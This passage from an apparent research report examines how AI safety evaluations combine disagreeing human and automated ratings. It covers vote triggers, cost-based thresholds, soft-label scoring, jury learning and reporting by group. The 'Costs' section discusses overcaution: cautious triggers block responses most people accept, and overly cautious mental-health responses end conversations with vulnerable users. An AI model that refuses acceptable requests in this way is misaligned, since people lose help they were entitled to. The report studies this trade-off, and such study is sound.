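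If an evaluation follows the most concerned group, any group can block a response. This prevents other raters from outvoting people whom a response insults, or specialists who recognise a danger that others miss. The rule makes sense only if overlooking a group's concern is worse than blocking a response that most of the other raters accept.

The 20 percent trigger does not take into account who objects. It gives more influence to cautious people in any group and depends on their objections being genuine, which is risky if raters make many mistakes. In DICES, accidental "yes" answers to only 2 percent of the questions would have caused almost every conversation to fail under a 20 percent trigger.

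A low trigger also needs a large panel. With three raters, a single objection exceeds 20 percent, so a response that only 5 percent of people object to would fail 14 percent of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may reflect different standards or just one person misreading the post.

### Deriving a trigger from costs

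A developer can choose a trigger by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a response is harmful, M the cost of missing a harm and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the response has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any output with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful, since 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A 50 percent threshold would be right if the two mistakes were equally bad, and a 20 percent threshold would be right if a missed harm were four times as bad.

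Using this formula with the raters' votes treats the share of "unsafe" votes as the probability of harm, but the two can differ a lot even when the dispute is about a fact. Suppose half of all responses are harmful and each rater is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If 35 percent of the raters voted "unsafe," the response would almost certainly be safe. Real raters share some mistakes, so their votes would be weaker evidence, but the probability of harm still needn't be 35 percent. The developer could estimate it by having specialists check earlier responses that about 35 percent of raters had called unsafe. If only 6 percent of those turned out to be harmful, the new response should pass under the 10 percent trigger.

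No such check is possible when raters agree about what a response would do but disagree about whether that is acceptable. The 35 percent is then the share of people who object. An evaluator can still use the same arithmetic to weigh their interests against everyone else's. If allowing the response causes each objector nine times the loss that blocking it causes each other person, blocking causes the smaller total loss once more than 10 percent of people object. But this assumes that losses to different people can be added, and that every objection counts whatever the reason, even offense at an accurate astronomy lesson.

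OpenAI describes a similar trade-off in detecting conversations about rare mental health emergencies. It accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but doesn't say how many it would accept to avoid missing one real case.

### Publishing the labels and scoring the split

If an evaluation publishes each rater's label, with a code for the rater and their group, readers can apply any of the four rules themselves. A soft label, such as 35 percent unsafe and 65 percent safe, is enough for a majority vote or a 20 percent trigger, but not for the rules that use groups, because it doesn't show who objected.

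Soft labels can be used to test whether a classifier or automated judge predicts how divided people are. A common score is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Lower scores are better, and 0 is a perfect match. If a model predicts 25 percent unsafe and 75 percent safe for the example, its distance is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A model that predicts unanimous agreement on "safe" scores 0.70.

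Severity scales need a score that accounts for the order of the levels. Suppose everyone rates a response 3 out of 5 for harm. Predictions that everyone would say 2 or that everyone would say 5 have the same Manhattan distance from the actual ratings, although the first is closer. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of ratings that would have to move by the number of steps, so it gives 1 for the first prediction and 2 for the second.

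The 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition to predict how people's labels differ, used both distances. Its organisers had dropped an older score, cross-entropy, because of its counterintuitive properties (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). For example, a perfect prediction of a 35-to-65 split has a cross-entropy of 0.65, which is worse than the 0.51 for predicting a 60-to-40 split when everyone chose the label predicted to get 60%.

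Fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another. For each item, teams could predict how the raters' labels split, each rater's own label, or both. On irony, the best predictions of the split had an average Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that made the same guess every time. With two labels, the best predictions were therefore off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline by about 26.

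Predicting each person's labels was harder. The winning system got 28.9 percent of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Results were better on two smaller datasets in which the same four people had labelled everything.

The winner's main advantage came from showing a language model a rater's earlier labels. Adding the rater's demographics made almost no difference. The second-placed team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) also predicted each rater's label from examples and then combined the predictions into a soft label. All three leading teams predicted individual raters' labels before combining them, so rater codes can be useful even to a developer who only wants to know the overall split.

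These results may not carry over to safety evaluations. None of the datasets was about harm, and every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well the systems would predict a new person's labels.

### One output for each rater

Training a classifier on majority labels discards the record of who disagreed. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a classifier that predicts each rater's label separately. A shared network processes the text, and each rater has their own final layer, trained on the labels that person gave. The developer combines the predicted labels at the end, so they can change the voting rule without retraining the model.

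The test used 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Both models in the table had to predict the majority label.

| | Trained on majority labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful posts caught | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 49.5% | 59.0% |
| F1, which combines the two | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Training time | 20.5 minutes | 22.3 minutes |

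The model with a separate output for each rater had a higher F1 than the majority-trained model but missed more hateful posts. For every 100 hateful posts, it missed 40 and raised about 42 false alarms, while the majority-trained model missed 31 and raised about 70. The majority-trained model is the better choice if missing a hateful post is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm, so it is better if a miss is nine times as bad. A developer could try to catch more posts with the separate outputs by flagging a post even when fewer than half of the raters are predicted to object, but the published scores cover only a majority vote.

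The spread of the predicted labels also helps identify likely mistakes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 0.25 (an even split). It averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. They suggest sending posts with a wide spread to human moderators, or treating a divided "not hateful" verdict as "hateful". Neither would catch every mistake, because the predicted labels were nearly unanimous for some of the model's errors.

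Training a model with a separate output for each rater works less well for raters who have labelled little. On a dataset of emotions, this method beat training on the majority label for only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed people with 1,000 or fewer labels, it was ahead for four, though by small margins. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling the groups. This predicted labels better than majority training or a separate model for each rater, and took less computation than separate models. It needs no demographic data, but a group could consist of people who misread the instructions in the same way.

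### Choosing a jury

With thousands of raters, a separate layer for each becomes impractical. Xu and Jurgens describe models that instead learn an embedding for each rater, a short list of numbers that summarises how that person labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to let developers choose whose judgments a classifier follows.

The developer specifies a jury, such as six people from group A and six from group B. The system draws 100 matching juries from the people in the dataset and predicts how each juror would label the new item. It averages the predictions within each jury, takes the median of those averages as the verdict, and reports how often different juries would have decided differently. If the system predicted the labels in the 100-rater example perfectly, about 21 percent of such juries would have a majority for "unsafe". The verdict would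 be "safe", but the developer would know that it depended partly on which jurors were drawn.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. In the example, moving two seats from group A to group B would raise the expected "unsafe" vote from 45 to 53 percent.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version that used raters' groups but not their individual identities. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning individual raters' habits. The average error fell more for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

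The researchers then asked online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries the researchers analysed, the proportion of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the proportion of non-White raters in the dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments. Pairs of raters disagreed more often on those comments (46.4 percent of the time) than on the rest (37.2 percent).

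The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of jurors mattered, because it changed the model as well as the jury. A fairer test would run the same jury model twice, once with the moderators' jurors and once with jurors in the dataset's original proportions.

### Predicting one person's judgment

Li and colleagues tested how well language models could predict each person's harm ratings in PluriHarms. They gave a model one person's ratings for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings for the other 50. The errors below are for GPT-4.1, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

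| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| Everyone's average ratings | 0.254 |
| A summary of the person's values, based on their ratings | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings | 0.196 |

Random guesses had an error of 0.386. Using the person's own ratings instead of the averages reduced the error by 23 percent, and GPT-5 gave almost the same result. The predictions were still off by about 20 points on the original 100-point scale. Some of the gain may come from learning how strict someone is rather than which harms they care about.

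Probabilities also worked better than yes-or-no verdicts. The safety classifier WildGuard had an error of 0.364 when the researchers used its estimated probability of harm. When they used its verdict instead, the error was 0.403, which is worse than random guessing.

Few users would rate 100 prompts before using a chatbot, and the raters judged prompts rather than responses. Predicting a person's ratings could still help a product adjust to how much profanity that person tolerates. Such predictions are less suitable for judging harm to other people, because a user who sees nothing wrong with fraud isn't the one who would lose money to it.

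### Sending contested items to further review

Disagreement can show which responses need more attention. Jafari and colleagues recommend human review or more cautious behaviour from the system when disagreement is high. They would average experts' scores only on questions where agreement is adequate.

Further review works best when reviewers know what the dispute is about. A specialist can settle a dispute about a fact, but if raters disagree about how much risk is acceptable, another expert's verdict only adds one more opinion. Whoever is responsible for the safety policy has to decide how much risk to accept.

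The form of the question also affects which items appear contested. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge responses from 720 conversations in Anthropic's data, both by scoring them individually and by choosing between pairs. The two sets of strongly disputed items had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two raters per item, one odd answer can make an item look contested, so noise probably explains part of the mismatch. Still, a developer who sent only the disputed items to reviewers would have sent quite different ones depending on the form of the question.

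Jafari and colleagues also want experts to state their clinical outlook before they start rating. The results would then show, for example, that safety-first clinicians passed a response and engagement-focused ones failed it. A crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose outlook suited its work, but the developer of a general chatbot can't know whether its next user will be in crisis.

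Recording outlooks beforehand would prevent researchers from fitting an explanation to scores they had already seen. The outlooks still might not predict the scores well, and for the three psychiatrists they did so only loosely. Before using outlooks to weight experts' scores, a developer should check that experts with the same declared outlook agree more with one another than with everyone else.

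### Reporting results by group

An evaluation can report each group's failure rate beside the overall one. In a pilot evaluation of AI applications, the US standards agency NIST (2025) kept trained annotators' labels separate from users' perceptions. It arranged the scores in a tree so readers could see what went into the overall result.

One application was supposed to discuss television programmes without revealing the plot. In realistic use, annotators' labels gave it a risk score of 3.58 out of 10, and users' perceptions gave it 5.00. The tree averages these two scores to get 4.29 for realistic use, then takes the highest score from three kinds of test, which makes the application's overall score 4.29 as well. If it had taken the highest score at both steps, the application would have scored 5.00. NIST published the separate scores, so readers can work this out and apply a different rule.

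### The costs

Large panels are expensive. *BabelSafe* paid raters $12 an hour, and the median time spent on each conversation in DICES was two minutes. At those rates, collecting 100 ratings for each of 1,000 conversations would cost $40,000 in wages, while collecting three for each would cost $1,200. Clinicians would cost far more. Models that predict raters' labels are cheaper to run, but training them still requires labels from people, and their predictions may differ from the ratings people would actually give.

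Small groups give unreliable results. If 21 of 30 people in a group object, the 95 percent confidence interval for the group's true rate is about 52 to 83 percent. If 7 of 10 object, the interval is about 40 to 89 percent, so it's unclear whether most of the group objects. Giving each small group a veto makes this worse, because a chance majority in any one group can block a response. Suppose a developer divides 50 raters into ten groups of five, and each rater has the same 20 percent chance of calling a response unsafe. At least one group would have a majority for "unsafe" 45 percent of the time.

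Detailed information about raters also puts their privacy at risk. Gordon and colleagues point out that sexual orientation may matter when choosing a jury, but that someone could identify raters by linking the dataset to other records. Publishing only group totals protects raters better, but readers then can't regroup them or check for careless ones.

Cautious rules also block more responses that are acceptable. A 10 percent trigger can reject a response that 89 of 100 people consider safe. Jafari and colleagues warn that excessive caution in mental health may end conversations with people who have little access to professional care, while too little caution may endanger people in acute crisis. The harm of blocking a safe response, compared with that of allowing a harmful one, can therefore differ between users of the same chatbot, and the trigger depends on that comparison.

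Keeping every label also gives developers more room to choose a convenient rule after seeing the results. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a way to restore safeguards in modified language models, compared five labelling rules, most of them based on votes by the same three automated judges. One rule counted a response to a harmful request as a refusal if any judge did. For smaller models, this rule made the safeguards look more effective than a majority vote did. If each judge independently mistook a harmful answer for a refusal 10 percent of the time, the any-judge rule would misclassify 27 percent of harmful answers, compared with 3 percent under a majority vote.

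The paper used majority vote, the less flattering rule, for its main results, but another developer could choose the more flattering one. To prevent this, evaluators should fix their rule, groups and cost ratio before anyone sees the labels, and also publish the results under the main alternatives.

### Use in release decisions

No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses soft labels, jury learning, group vetoes or personalised harm predictions to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI comes closest to discussing the problem. It says it uses evaluations developed with clinicians to test new models before release, and that measuring disagreement helps it understand where professional opinions differ. But it doesn't explain how disagreement among clinicians affects a model's score or whether it could delay a release.

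DICES and PluriHarms preserve individual ratings, but they are research datasets, and no company is known to use either to set a launch threshold. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study designed juries for a hypothetical platform, and NIST's evaluation was a pilot. Companies publish little about how they combine human judgments, so they may be using such methods privately.
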